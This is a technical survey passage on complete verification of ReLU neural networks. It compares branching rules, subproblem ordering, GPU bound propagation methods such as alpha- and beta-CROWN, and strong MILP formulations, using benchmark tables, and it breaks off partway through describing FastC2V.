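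BaBSR and MIPplanet each won on some benchmarks. On the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR was clearly better throughout. On a reduced version with 1,226 ReLUs, it was well ahead on easy properties, but MIPplanet slightly overtook it on the hardest ones. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's score becomes less accurate after many splits, and the reduced network allows far more splits before time runs out because an LP takes only 0.17 seconds. MIPplanet was also the best tool on TwinStream, a set of small synthetic networks in which the neurons of a layer are highly correlated. Fixing one of these neurons shifts the bounds of the others, but BaBSR's score treats them as unchanged.

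The best-known comparison uses the OVAL benchmark, which also appeared in the 2020 verification competition as "oval20". It has three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, Base, Wide and Deep, all trained with certified training. Each network has 100 properties, with a time limit of one hour per property. A property states that no perturbation of one image up to a given ε makes the network score one particular wrong label above the correct one.

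The table shows how often each tool timed out. Zhang and colleagues collected the published figures from the literature. The rerun figures come from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021), where both methods ran on six cores of the same type of CPU.

| Network | ReLUs | Full MILP in Gurobi, published | BaBSR, published | Full MILP in Gurobi, rerun | BaBSR, rerun |
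|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3,172 | 68% | 36% | 57% | 25% |
| Wide | 6,244 | 46% | 49% | 38% | 17% |
| Deep | 6,756 | 40% | 39% | 25% | 7% |

BaBSR was ahead on all three networks in the rerun, whereas it had a real advantage only on Base in the published figures, which combine results from different papers and machines. De Palma and colleagues had changed BaBSR to bound several subproblems in parallel on different cores, which may explain much of its improvement on Wide and Deep.

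The choice of properties also favours BaBSR. OVAL is a subset of a larger collection by Lu and Kumar, who used BaBSR itself to search for values of ε that made properties hard but feasible to prove. On Wide and Deep, they allowed two hours per property and BaBSR proved every one, so the collection contains no properties for these networks that BaBSR fails on but Gurobi might solve. OVAL's one-hour limit works against BaBSR, however, because its mean time on these networks was over 4,000 seconds and many of its proofs become timeouts. Nearly all the properties are true, so the benchmark is a poor test of finding counterexamples.

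On larger networks, BaBSR's lead almost disappears. De Palma and colleagues also ran both methods on two CIFAR-10 networks with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs. Both timed out on 25.6% of the properties on the first network, while on the second Gurobi timed out on 37.5% and BaBSR on 35.7%. BaBSR processed an average of only 32 subproblems on the first network, which is too few splits for even a very good branching rule to make much difference.

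A custom branching rule on top of an LP solver often did better than Gurobi's own search, but the time needed to solve the LPs limited it on large networks. The GPU verifiers in the same published table avoid those LPs and have far fewer timeouts.

### Imitating strong branching

Lu and Kumar tried to match the quality of strong branching with less computation. They trained a graph neural network (GNN), a network that takes a graph as input, to predict which split strong branching would choose. The graph is the network being verified, and each neuron carries data such as its bounds and its value in the LP solution. The GNN passes information forwards and backwards through the layers, then scores every unstable neuron.

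To generate the GNN's training data, Lu and Kumar ran strong branching on only a subset of neurons, because running it on all of them would have taken too long. The subset included the neurons BaBSR ranked highest and some chosen at random from each layer. They scored each split by how far it raised the bounds of the two children towards zero. During verification, if the GNN's choice brings too little improvement, the program uses a fast heuristic instead.

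This experiment is better evidence about branching than the comparison with MIPplanet is, because the GNN replaced only BaBSR's branching rule and left the LP bounds unchanged. On the hardest properties of the Base network, the GNN reduced the mean number of branches from 2,494 to 995 and the timeout rate from 41% to 22%. It also roughly halved the number of branches on Wide and Deep, although it was trained only on data from Base.

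Filtered smart branching (FSB), which De Palma and colleagues introduced, needs no training. It uses cheap scores to draw up a shortlist and then tests the candidates:

1. Compute two scores for every unstable neuron. One is a modified BaBSR score, intended to favour splits that help both children, and the other is the loss t alone.
2. In each layer, keep the best neuron under each score.
3. For each neuron on this shortlist, bound both children with fast bound propagation.
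4. Split the neuron whose weaker child has the highest bound.

The Base network has three hidden layers, so the shortlist has at most six neurons and FSB computes at most twelve bounds. Full strong branching could need more than 6,000 LPs for the same decision if every neuron were unstable.

De Palma and colleagues compared the three rules in one verifier, which bounded the subproblems on a GPU with the same method for all three. The table gives the mean number of subproblems, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

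| Rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 146,700 (20%) | 67,496 (11%) | 15,443 (4%) |
| GNN | 92,904 (14%) | 25,337 (6%) | 3,959 (1%) |
| FSB | 85,434 (12%) | 20,324 (6%) | 1,702 (0%) |

FSB needed about a ninth as many subproblems as BaBSR on Deep and about 40% fewer on Base. Choosing the splits took negligible time under all three rules, so the smaller trees shortened the runs, and the mean time on Deep fell from 234 to 32 seconds. The GNN came close to FSB in these tests, but a user would first have to train it, and its choices may be worse on problems unlike the training data. FSB became the standard rule in α,β-CROWN.

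### Lookahead branching

FSB looks only one split ahead. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, tested whether it pays to look further. Their method, published in July 2026, simulates a split on each candidate, lets a cheap rule choose a second neuron in each child, and splits again. In α,β-CROWN, BaBSR supplies 15 candidates, which gives 60 grandchildren to bound for one decision. The score of a candidate is

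$$S = S_0 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S^+ S^-}{S^+ + S^- + 1},$$

where S₀ measures the immediate benefit of the split, and S⁺ and S⁻ measure the benefit of the second split in the two branches. The fraction rewards balance. It is about 0.8 if the branches score 9 and 1, but about 2.3 if both score 5.

Lookahead takes a lot of computation, so α,β-CROWN uses it only for the first five rounds of branching and then switches to FSB. Davis and colleagues report average speed-ups of 15% to 24% on six image classifiers, for properties that needed branching. The number of properties proved rose only from 411 to 413. Using lookahead for just the first round preserved most of the time savings on three of the networks, which suggests that the earliest splits matter most.

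The gains were larger but less consistent in Marabou, a verifier that runs on CPUs and combines branching with logical reasoning. On the NAP benchmark, adding lookahead to BaBSR raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235. Other settings for the lookahead depth and number of candidates solved between 36 and 47. On most of the MNIST networks, the number of solved problems hardly changed. The effect on runtime also varied widely, with one easy problem slowing from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds and a hard one speeding up from 538 to 66 seconds. In Marabou, the simulated splits can also yield lemmas that fix other neurons, which a later section covers.

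FSB and lookahead both closely follow strong branching. They try out a split, bound the resulting subproblems and prefer splits that help in both. In practice, MILP solvers also test only a shortlist of candidates. Davis and colleagues describe FSB as lookahead with a depth of one, and they cite earlier work on lookahead in MILP solvers for the idea of spending the most effort near the root.

The verifiers depart from the solver's defaults mainly in how they bound the trial subproblems. Strong branching uses the same LP relaxation that the solver then uses in the search. FSB uses a looser bound than the one the verifier later uses to decide whether to discard a subproblem, so it may rank the candidates wrongly. But each test takes only a few backward passes, so FSB can test its shortlist at every split. Unlike reliability branching, it keeps no record of past branches.

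### The order of the subproblems

A verifier must also decide which subproblem to explore next. If the property is true, the search has to discard every branch, and changing the order does not shrink the tree as long as the splits and bounds stay the same. The order matters when a counterexample exists, because the search can stop as soon as it finds one.

BaBSR takes the subproblem with the lowest bound first. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a verifier that ranks subproblems by both their bounds and the number of splits that led to them. After more splits the relaxation is more accurate, so a negative bound is more likely to reflect a real counterexample. One version of Oliva always takes the subproblem ranked most likely to contain a counterexample. The other is based on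 simulated annealing, a randomized search method, and explores lower-ranked subproblems early on in case the ranking is misleading.

On 690 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing tools on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. It was particularly efficient on problems with a counterexample. In a verifier that starts with an attack, a better order of subproblems can only help with counterexamples that the attack missed. The Oliva paper also compares it with a search that takes subproblems in the order they were created, which is a weaker baseline than BaBSR's rule.

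The order of subproblems can matter for true properties too, if the bounds improve during the search. The 2022 verifier by Zhang and colleagues receives new cuts from a MILP solver as it searches, so it takes the subproblems with the highest bounds first. These often need few cuts or none, and the harder ones can be left until stronger cuts are available.

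## Bounding: GPU bound propagation against simplex

On the larger CIFAR-10 networks, Gurobi took so long to solve the LPs that BaBSR's branching rule hardly mattered. The verifiers that overtook BaBSR compute bounds for their subproblems on a GPU.

### Why simplex stays on the CPU

Each step of simplex, called a pivot, swaps one constraint in the basis for another. The solver must solve a few systems of linear equations to compute the result of the swap, and the next pivot cannot begin until this one has finished. To solve the equations quickly, the solver stores the basis matrix as a product of sparse triangular matrices, whose pattern of nonzero entries changes as the basis does. The calculations are therefore short, irregular and dependent on one another, whereas a GPU needs thousands of identical operations on regular blocks of numbers to run at full speed.

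Running many LPs in parallel does not help much, because each follows its own sequence of pivots. Gurobi did not support GPUs when De Palma and colleagues ran their experiments in 2021, so they spread the LPs over six CPU cores.

Simplex was still a sensible choice among the LP methods of the time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) used Gurobi's dual simplex because it was faster on verification LPs, and reused earlier solutions where possible. But the total running time grows long when a verifier needs many LPs. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* gives the example of bounding every neuron of a 10,000-neuron network for ten images, which takes about 100,000 LPs. At ten seconds each, they would take one processor more than 11 days. That study used ECOS, an interior-point solver, so the long running time is not specific to simplex.

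Bound propagation suits a GPU much better than simplex does, since it consists mostly of matrix products and can handle many subproblems in one batch. For a convolutional layer, it can use the same fast routines used to train the network, whereas an LP solver typically receives the layer as a general matrix. De Palma and colleagues split 100 to 1,600 subproblems at a time. When their program also updated the pre-activation bounds, it computed up to 45,000 bounds at once.

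### Any multipliers give a valid bound

Bound propagation can stop early and still return a proof because of a basic fact about LPs. Take an LP that minimizes a linear function c(v), where every variable in v has a known range and the constraints have the form $g_i(v) \le 0$. Choose any multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$. At a point that satisfies the constraints, each product $\lambda_i g_i(v)$ is zero or negative, so adding these products to c(v) can only lower it. Minimizing the sum over the ranges alone, without the constraints, can only lower it further. If p* is the optimum of the LP, then

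$$q(\lambda) = \min_{v \in \text{ranges}} \Big[ c(v) + \sum_i \lambda_i g_i(v) \Big] \;\le\; p^*.$$

Computing q(λ) doesn't require a solver, because the function in brackets is linear and each variable goes to one end of its range. Every choice of multipliers, called a dual point, gives a valid bound. Better multipliers give a higher bound, and the best give exactly p*.

For example, in the two-neuron network from the first section, the top sides of the triangles are the constraints $y_s - \tfrac{1}{2}s - 1 \le 0$ and $y_d - \tfrac{1}{2}d - 1 \le 0$. If both have the multiplier λ, the bound on f is −1.5 for λ = 0, −1 for λ = ½, −0.5 for λ = 1 and −2 for λ = 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives the bound at λ = 0. The backward pass uses λ = 1, so it found the LP optimum of −0.5 directly.

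An ordinary simplex run that stops early has only a feasible point of the relaxation, whose value is too high to serve as a lower bound. Dual simplex can be stopped early and still give a valid bound, because each of its bases corresponds to a feasible point of the dual. De Palma and colleagues tried to exploit this by giving Gurobi about as much time as 400 iterations of their own GPU solver take. The bounds became much worse, yet the running time hardly fell. They attribute the small time saving to how long a single dual simplex iteration takes.

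The same principle works for relaxations other than the triangle. Dathathri and colleagues designed their solver for a semidefinite relaxation so that its bound is valid after every iteration. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) relies on the same principle for constraints that involve several neurons.

### Adjustable slopes: α-CROWN

CROWN makes one backward pass with fixed slopes. For the line αa below an unstable ReLU, it sets α to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, although any value in between would also be valid. In terms of multipliers, a share α of the weight goes to the constraint y ≥ a and the rest to y ≥ 0.

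The choice can decide whether a proof succeeds. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x + 0.1.$$

The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with αx gives the lower bound (α − ½)x + 0.1, whose minimum over the box is 0.1 − |α − ½|. CROWN sets α = 1 and gets −0.4, which is too loose to prove the property. With α = ½ the bound is 0.1, which proves the property without a split.

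*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses gradient ascent to find good slopes, a method now known as α-CROWN. In the example, the bound for α = 1 is lowest at x = −1. The derivative of αx with respect to α is x, which is −1 there, so gradient ascent reduces α. In a real network, the software that computes gradients for training also computes them for all the slopes at once. After each step, the program resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any slope above 1 to 1. The paper's verifier, Fast-and-Complete, takes 100 steps for the original problem and up to ten for each batch of subproblems.

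With fixed pre-activation bounds l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as the LP. But α-CROWN can also tighten l and u, which come from backward passes with slopes of their own. Better slopes in the early layers shrink the triangle relaxations in the later ones, and the gradient includes this effect. An LP solver has to treat l and u as constants, because the problem would no longer be linear if they were variables. α-CROWN can therefore give a tighter bound than an LP that uses unoptimized pre-activation bounds.

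Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 200 test images for each of two adversarially trained convolutional networks. The table gives the share of images proved robust without branching and the mean time per image.

| Method | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1.0%, 0.1 s | 21.5%, 0.5 s |
| LP with CROWN's pre-activation bounds | 3.5%, 22 s | 21.5%, 941 s |
| α-CROWN | 14.0%, 2.7 s | 21.5%, 5.5 s |
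| LP with α-CROWN's pre-activation bounds | 14.0%, 40 s | 21.5%, 977 s |

On the MNIST network, α-CROWN proved robustness for four times as many images as the LP with CROWN's bounds, in about an eighth of the time. When given the optimized bounds, the LP proved robustness for the same number of images as α-CROWN alone. On the CIFAR-10 network, neither α-CROWN nor the LPs improved on CROWN, and the LPs took more than 15 minutes per image.

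### Multipliers for the splits: β-CROWN

Slopes alone are not enough for a complete search, because CROWN ignores the conditions that come with the splits, such as a ≥ 0 for a neuron fixed as on. Suppose a verifier keeps α = 1 in the example above and splits the only neuron. If the neuron is on, then f is ½x + 0.1, and its minimum over the box is −0.4 at x = −1, where the neuron is actually off. If the neuron is off, then f is −½x + 0.1, and its minimum is −0.4 at x = 1, where the neuron is actually on. The split has not improved the bound, and there is no neuron left to split.

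β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, treats each condition as one more constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0. For a neuron fixed as on, it adds −βa to the bound, which is never positive when a ≥ 0. For a neuron fixed as off, it adds βa. In the example, the bound for the "on" branch becomes (½ − β)x + 0.1, and β = ½ raises its minimum to 0.1. The same value of β settles the "off" branch.

In a deeper network, the backward pass adds −β or +β to the coefficient of each split neuron's input and then continues to the previous layer. At the input layer it has an inequality of the form

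$$\min_{x \in C,\ \text{splits}} f(x) \;\ge\; \max_{\beta \ge 0}\ \min_{x \in C}\ (w + P\beta)^\top x + q^\top \beta + k.$$

Here w and k are the coefficients and the constant that CROWN would have found, while P and q collect the effects of the multipliers. If all multipliers are zero, the result is CROWN's bound. If the box has centre $x_0$ and extends by ε in each direction, the inner minimum is

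$$(w + P\beta)^\top x_0 - \varepsilon \lVert w + P\beta \rVert_1 + q^\top \beta + k.$$

For fixed slopes, the bound is a concave function of β, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a poor local maximum. Wang and colleagues prove that the best α and β together give the same bound as the LP with split constraints, as long as the pre-activation bounds are fixed. In practice, they stop after 20 gradient steps and use the bound they have reached.

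The multipliers also let the verifier detect contradictory splits. Suppose one neuron has input x and is off, while another has input x − 0.5 and is on. No value of x satisfies both conditions. Giving both the multiplier β adds βx − β(x − 0.5) = 0.5β to the bound, which grows without limit as β increases. The verifier discards the subproblem as soon as the bound passes zero.

Fast-and-Complete, which came before β-CROWN, has no such multipliers, so unlike β-CROWN it needs an LP solver to guarantee completeness. Xu and colleagues give an example in which two neurons receive the same input x from [−1, 1] and their outputs cancel, so f is always zero. The branch with the first neuron off and the second on is impossible, but bound propagation treats f as −x there and returns a lower bound of −1. Fast-and-Complete calls the LP solver when 12,000 unsolved subproblems have accumulated or when bound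 propagation makes no further progress. If the LP settles a subproblem, the program also tries the LP on its parent, because settling the parent removes all of its descendants.

### Replacing Gurobi's LPs in BaBSR

De Palma and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment on bounding. They kept BaBSR's branching rule and changed only the method that bounds the subproblems. Gurobi solved its LPs on six cores of an Intel i7-6850K processor, while the other bounding methods ran on one Nvidia Titan Xp GPU. In every version, the GPU did the remaining computations, such as choosing the splits.

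Their main alternative is based on Lagrangian decomposition, which cuts the network into single layers. At each cut, it makes two copies of the neurons' inputs. The copy $a^A$ is the output of the linear layer before the cut, and $a^B$ is what the ReLUs after the cut receive. The two should be equal, but the method drops this requirement and charges a price ρ for any difference:

$$q(\rho) = \min \Big[ f + \sum_k \rho_k^\top (a_k^B - a_k^A) \Big].$$

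Each layer can now be minimized on its own. For an unstable neuron, this means minimizing a linear function over a triangle. The minimum is always at a corner, so the program evaluates the function at all three corners and keeps the lowest value. It then adjusts ρ in the direction of $a^B - a^A$, which increases the penalty on the disagreement, and repeats. Any ρ gives a valid bound, and the best ρ gives the LP's bound. A second version, called Proximal, adds a quadratic penalty on the disagreement, which lets it calculate optimal step sizes.

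The table shows the mean time, the mean number of subproblems and the share of timeouts on the OVAL benchmark, with a one-hour limit per property. One-off propagation takes the better of two simple backward passes, those of CROWN and of Wong and Kolter. BaDNB, the complete verifier by De Palma and colleagues, also changes other parts of the search.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
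| BaBSR, Gurobi's LPs | 1,352 s; 7,014; 25% | 1,237 s; 2,737; 17% | 783 s; 848; 7% |
| BaBSR, Proximal | 809 s; 166,478; 20% | 499 s; 80,704; 10% | 207 s; 18,140; 3% |
| BaBSR, one-off propagation | 2,418 s; 725,628; 66% | 3,043 s; 736,415; 84% | 2,055 s; 382,353; 53% |
| BaDNB | 309 s; 38,497; 7% | 166 s; 11,259; 4% | 10.5 s; 368; 0% |

Proximal was faster than Gurobi on all three networks, by a factor of 1.7 on Base and 3.8 on Deep. On Base, it bounded about 206 subproblems per second and Gurobi about five. The overall speedup was much smaller than this 40-fold advantage because Proximal needed 24 times as many subproblems. The time limit explains part of that increase, since Gurobi had processed few subproblems when it timed out. But on Deep, where Gurobi rarely timed out, Proximal still processed 21 times as many.

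One-off propagation was by far the worst method, even though it handled the most subproblems, because its bounds were so loose that the search often failed to finish. De Palma and colleagues point out that it also starts from scratch on every subproblem, whereas Proximal starts from the multipliers it found for the parent. Reusing them serves the same purpose as dual simplex's warm start.

Gurobi could not use the GPU, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware. Faster bounding also explains only part of BaDNB's improvement. On the two larger CIFAR-10 networks, replacing Gurobi with Proximal reduced timeouts only from 25.6% to 22.0% and from 35.7% to 33.9%, while BaDNB reduced them to 4.9% and 14.3%.

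Besides using the FSB branching rule, BaDNB makes two changes to balance the speed and tightness of its bounds. It computes pre-activation bounds with CROWN once, at the root, instead of updating them after every split. On Base, this increased the mean number of subproblems from about 57,000 to 97,000 but reduced the mean time from 385 to 329 seconds. BaDNB also adjusts the number of Proximal iterations during the search, because splits tend to improve the bound less deeper in the tree, and at some point more iterations raise it faster than more splits. Adjusting the iterations reduced the mean time on Wide from 230 to 166 seconds.

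### Fast-and-Complete and β-CROWN on the same benchmark

Xu and colleagues tested tighter bounds and larger batches separately, on the three OVAL networks but with a different selection of properties. On the Deep network, BaBSR with an LP solver took 2,855 seconds on average. Processing subproblems in batches with unoptimized slopes took 2,999 seconds, so the GPU's parallelism did not help while the bounds were too loose for the search to make progress. Optimizing the slopes cut the average to 287 seconds with one split at a time and to 82 seconds with batches.

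Wang and colleagues later compared the methods on the standard OVAL properties. The table again lists the mean time, the mean number of branches and the share of timeouts. The figures for BaBSR and Fast-and-Complete come from their developers, so the methods did not all run on the same machine. β-CROWN ran on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a newer GPU than De Palma and colleagues had used.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
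|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with an LP solver | 2,368 s; 1,021; 36% | 2,871 s; 813; 49% | 2,751 s; 401; 39% |
| Fast-and-Complete | 695 s; 119,523; 17% | 496 s; 80,520; 9% | 106 s; 2,455; 1% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR branching | 226 s; 509,609; 6% | 118 s; 217,691; 3% | 6.1 s; 205; 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB branching | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB branching, one CPU core | 249 s; 7,886; 4% | 178 s; 2,750; 4% | 47 s; 41; 0% |

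With the same branching rule, β-CROWN took about a tenth of the LP-based verifier's time on Base, although it explored 500 times as many branches. Switching to the FSB branching rule halved β-CROWN's time.

If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three timeouts on Base account for 108 seconds of β-CROWN's 118-second average, and the 97 solved properties took about 11 seconds each on average. By the same calculation, the LP-based BaBSR averaged almost 1,700 seconds per solved property. Most of the 208,000 branches probably come from the few properties that ran on the GPU for up to an hour, because a single CPU core solved 96% of the properties with an average of under 8,000 branches.

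The CPU row is the best evidence that the GPU explains only part of the speedup. Without a GPU, β-CROWN was still more than nine times as fast on Base as the published LP-based BaBSR, though it had a newer processor and a better branching rule. Xu and colleagues report that Fast-and-Complete also clearly beat BaBSR, even on one core. The GPU helped more on Deep, where β-CROWN needed 41 branches with or without it and the time fell from 47 to 5.7 seconds. Using 16 cores instead of one hardly helped, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the software library was the limitation.

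Another experiment measured β-CROWN's speed with parts of it switched off. When the pre-activation bounds were not jointly optimized, the mean time on Base was 234 seconds with only the slopes adjustable, 174 seconds with only the split multipliers, and 140 seconds with both. Jointly optimizing the pre-activation bounds as well reduced it to 118 seconds. On Deep, this last step made the search slightly slower, because looser bounds were enough to prove those properties.

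### Many cheap bounds or a few tight ones

If a loose bound is just below zero, another split may raise it above zero. But each additional level of splits doubles the size of the tree if no branch ends early.

On Base, β-CROWN with FSB processed about 1,760 branches per second, while the LP-based BaBSR processed one every 2.3 seconds. β-CROWN was therefore roughly 4,000 (about 2¹²) times faster per branch, so it could split every branch 12 levels deeper and still take about the same time. It needs far less extra splitting than that, because its bounds come close to the LP's when α and β are well chosen. They are looser mainly because β-CROWN, like BaDNB, does not recompute all the pre-activation bounds after each split.

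Semidefinite relaxations can be tighter than the triangle relaxation, but they also compared poorly with bound propagation. On the CIFAR-10 network from the α-CROWN comparison, Dathathri and colleagues' semidefinite solver took more than 25 hours per image and proved 32.8% of the images robust, while β-CROWN with branching proved 46.5% in an average of 32 seconds. On the MNIST network, the semidefinite solver proved 43.4% and β-CROWN proved 70.5%.

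Bounds that are quick to compute stop being worthwhile when they are too loose for the splits to make up the difference, as with one-off propagation. They are also less attractive on very small networks, where tighter bounds take little time to compute. For fully connected MNIST networks with five or eight layers of 100 or 200 neurons, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time budget solving MILPs in Gurobi to compute pre-activation bounds before β-CROWN started its search. They found these tighter bounds helpful but say the approach does not scale beyond such networks.

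On large networks, GPU memory limits how many subproblems can be processed at once. β-CROWN used batches of 1,024 subproblems on the OVAL networks, but only ten on a larger convolutional CIFAR-10 network and eight on a residual one. Sometimes the triangle relaxation is also so loose that even an enormous number of splits is not enough. Adding constraints to the relaxation can then help more than faster bounding, as the sections on strong formulations and cuts describe.

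### Linear programs on GPUs

In 2021, Wang and colleagues listed the inability to use GPUs as a drawback of LP-based verifiers, but first-order methods now solve large LPs on GPUs. These methods use only gradients and multiplications by the constraint matrix. Many are based on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which updates the solution and the multipliers in turn, without a basis or a matrix factorization. Examples include PDLP, its GPU version cuPDLP and a solver in Nvidia's cuOpt library.

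The recent *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) applies a version of PDHG to an enlarged problem whose solutions give either the optimum of the original LP or a proof that it has none. This could be useful in verification, where contradictory splits produce LPs without a solution. The method also efficiently handles upper and lower limits on variables and constraints, which are common in verification LPs.

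First-order solvers usually stop at an approximate solution, but their bounds would still be valid, apart from rounding errors. Every variable in a verification LP has a known range, so the formula for q(λ) gives a valid bound for any nonnegative multipliers. An approximate solution would only make the bound somewhat looser. Warm starts should also be possible in principle, since Proximal, itself a first-order method, already starts from the parent's multipliers.

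GPU LP solvers therefore weaken the case against linear programming more than they weaken the case for specialized verifiers. De Palma and colleagues' solvers and β-CROWN already solve the LP's dual with first-order methods. They also use the structure of convolutional layers and process many related subproblems in one batch, whereas general GPU solvers mainly aim to solve one very large LP quickly. Even a perfect LP solver would have to keep the pre-activation bounds fixed while it runs, but α-CROWN can change them.

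Tests on general LPs are a poor guide to how much of the gap such a solver would close in practice. The benchmark Lu and Tang built for H-PDLP consists of 229 infeasible and 105 unbounded LPs derived from the MIPLIB 2017 collection. A verifier would instead need bounds for thousands of small LPs that describe the same network and differ only in a few splits.

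## Strong formulations: tighter encodings of one or several neurons

Simplex, Proximal and β-CROWN all bound a subproblem with the same relaxation, in which every unstable neuron has its own triangle. A strong formulation is a MILP encoding whose LP relaxation is tighter than the big-M encoding's. Each bound takes longer to compute, but the search may need far fewer bounds.

### What the big-M encoding loses

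For a ReLU with a single input a, the triangle cannot be improved because it is the convex hull of the function's graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. But a is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the big-M encoding limits y using only that sum.

The two-neuron network from the first section shows what this loses. At the root, the LP solution had inputs (1, −1), where s = 0, and $y_s$ = 1. The triangle allows this because s = 0 is halfway between s = −2, where the ReLU outputs 0, and s = 2, where it outputs 2. But the only inputs with those two sums are (−1, −1) and (1, 1), whose midpoint is (0, 0). The point (1, −1) is a corner of the box, so it is not an average of any other inputs. A relaxation that took $x_1$ and $x_2$ into account separately would have to give the true output of 0 there.

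*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) shows that the big-M relaxation's error can be arbitrarily large. Its example is a neuron that sums n inputs, each between −γ and γ, with n even. When the inputs alternate between γ and −γ, their sum is 0, but the relaxation allows an output of γn/2. The two-neuron example is the case γ = 1 and n = 2.

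A standard remedy in integer programming is the extended formulation, which gives each neuron its own copy of all its inputs. Its LP relaxation is as tight as possible for a single neuron, but the number of variables grows with the product of the sizes of neighbouring layers, so even the LP soon becomes too large to solve.

### One inequality for every subset of the inputs

Anderson and colleagues obtain the same tightness without extra variables. Let the neuron's input be $a = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, where each $x_i$ has a known range. Let $p_i$ be the end of that range at which $w_i x_i$ is smallest, and $q_i$ the end at which it is largest. For every subset I of the inputs, they add the inequality

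$$y \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i\big(x_i - p_i(1 - z)\big) + \Big(b + \sum_{i \notin I} w_i q_i\Big) z.$$

The inequality holds for the true ReLU at both values of z. If z = 0, y is 0 and the right side is a sum of nonnegative terms $w_i(x_i - p_i)$. If z = 1, the right side is a with the terms outside I replaced by their largest possible values, so it is at least a.

When I is empty, the inequality is y ≤ uz, and when I contains every input, it is y ≤ a − l(1 − z), where l and u come from interval arithmetic. The big-M encoding therefore uses two of the family's 2ⁿ inequalities. Anderson and colleagues prove that none of the others is redundant and that the full family is ideal, meaning that z is 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxation. This result applies to a single neuron, and the LP for a whole network can still have fractional solutions.

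A neuron with 100 inputs has too many of these inequalities for any solver to list, but a solver can find the most violated one in linear time. At a given LP solution, input i contributes $w_i x_i - w_i p_i(1 - z)$ to the right side if it is in I and $w_i q_i z$ if it is not. Choosing the smaller value for each input therefore minimizes the right side. If y exceeds this minimum, the corresponding inequality is a cut. Otherwise, the solution satisfies the whole family.

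At the root of the example, the solution at s is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, $y_s = 1$ and z = ½. For $x_1$, the two contributions are 1.5 and 0.5, so it stays out of I. For $x_2$, they are −0.5 and 0.5, so it goes in. With I = {2}, z cancels out:

$$y_s \;\le\; x_2 + (1 - z) + z = 1 + x_2.$$

The right side is 0 at (1, −1), so the cut rules out $y_s = 1$ there. This cut alone does not raise the bound, because the LP solution can move to (1, 1), where the relaxation is inexact at d. The same calculation there gives $y_d \le 1 - x_2$. Summing the two cuts gives $y_s + y_d \le 2$, so f is at least 0.5. Two cuts prove the property without branching, whereas the search in the first section needed five nodes.

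### The inequalities inside Gurobi

Anderson and colleagues tested the family as cuts in Gurobi 7.5.2 on two convolutional MNIST networks that had not been trained to be easy to verify. They ran Gurobi on one thread for up to 30 minutes per problem and turned off its built-in cuts when adding their own.

On the smaller network, with ε = 0.1, the new cuts reduced the average time from 1,233 to 174 seconds. Gurobi with default settings was never the fastest and failed to finish 79 of the 100 problems, and without any cuts it finished none. The extended formulation took 890 seconds on average and timed out on 19 problems.

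For the larger network, with about 3,600 ReLUs, the comparison covered only the bounds at the root. The solver was maximizing a rival label's score minus the correct label's score, so a bound below zero would have proved the property.

| Setting | Bound at the root | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M encoding, no cuts | 302 | 3.1 s |
| Big-M encoding, new cuts only | 255 | 8.1 s |
| Big-M encoding, Gurobi's cuts, stopped after 15 s | 290 | 15 s |
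| Big-M encoding, Gurobi's cuts | 247 | 613 s |
| Extended formulation | LP not solved | 1,800 s |

The new cuts achieved most of the improvement that Gurobi's own cuts did, in about a seventy-fifth of the time. Knowing the structure of a ReLU helped, since Gurobi must derive useful cuts from the constraints alone. Still, a bound of 255 is far from zero. Even with the tighter relaxation, this network would still have needed an enormous amount of branching, which the experiment did not attempt.

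### The convex relaxation barrier

Around the same time, other researchers asked how much an incomplete verifier, which does not branch, could achieve with triangles alone. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* shows that the existing LP-based and bound-propagation methods all fit one framework in which each activation has its own convex relaxation. For ReLU networks, solving the triangle LP exactly, including to compute the bounds of hidden neurons, gives the best result possible in this framework. In the experiments, doing this for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary and robust training took more than 22 CPU-years.

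The exact solutions closed little of the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could disprove. The paper calls this limit the convex relaxation barrier. A verifier can't overcome it with a faster LP solver or better slopes, so it has to branch or use a relaxation from outside the framework.

Anderson and colleagues' inequalities are outside it because they relax the weighted sum and the ReLU together. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, which shares four of their authors, rewrites the family without z so that bound propagation can use it. For the neuron s in the example, the upper limits become

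$$y_s \le 1 + x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_s \le 1 + x_2.$$

Their average is the top side of the triangle, $y_s \le \tfrac{1}{2}s + 1$, which is therefore redundant. In general, the number of these inequalities still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but finding the most violated one again takes linear time.

The paper's fast method, FastC2V, uses them as follows:

1. Run an ordinary backward pass with the triangles, which gives a bound and the input at which the bound is lowest.
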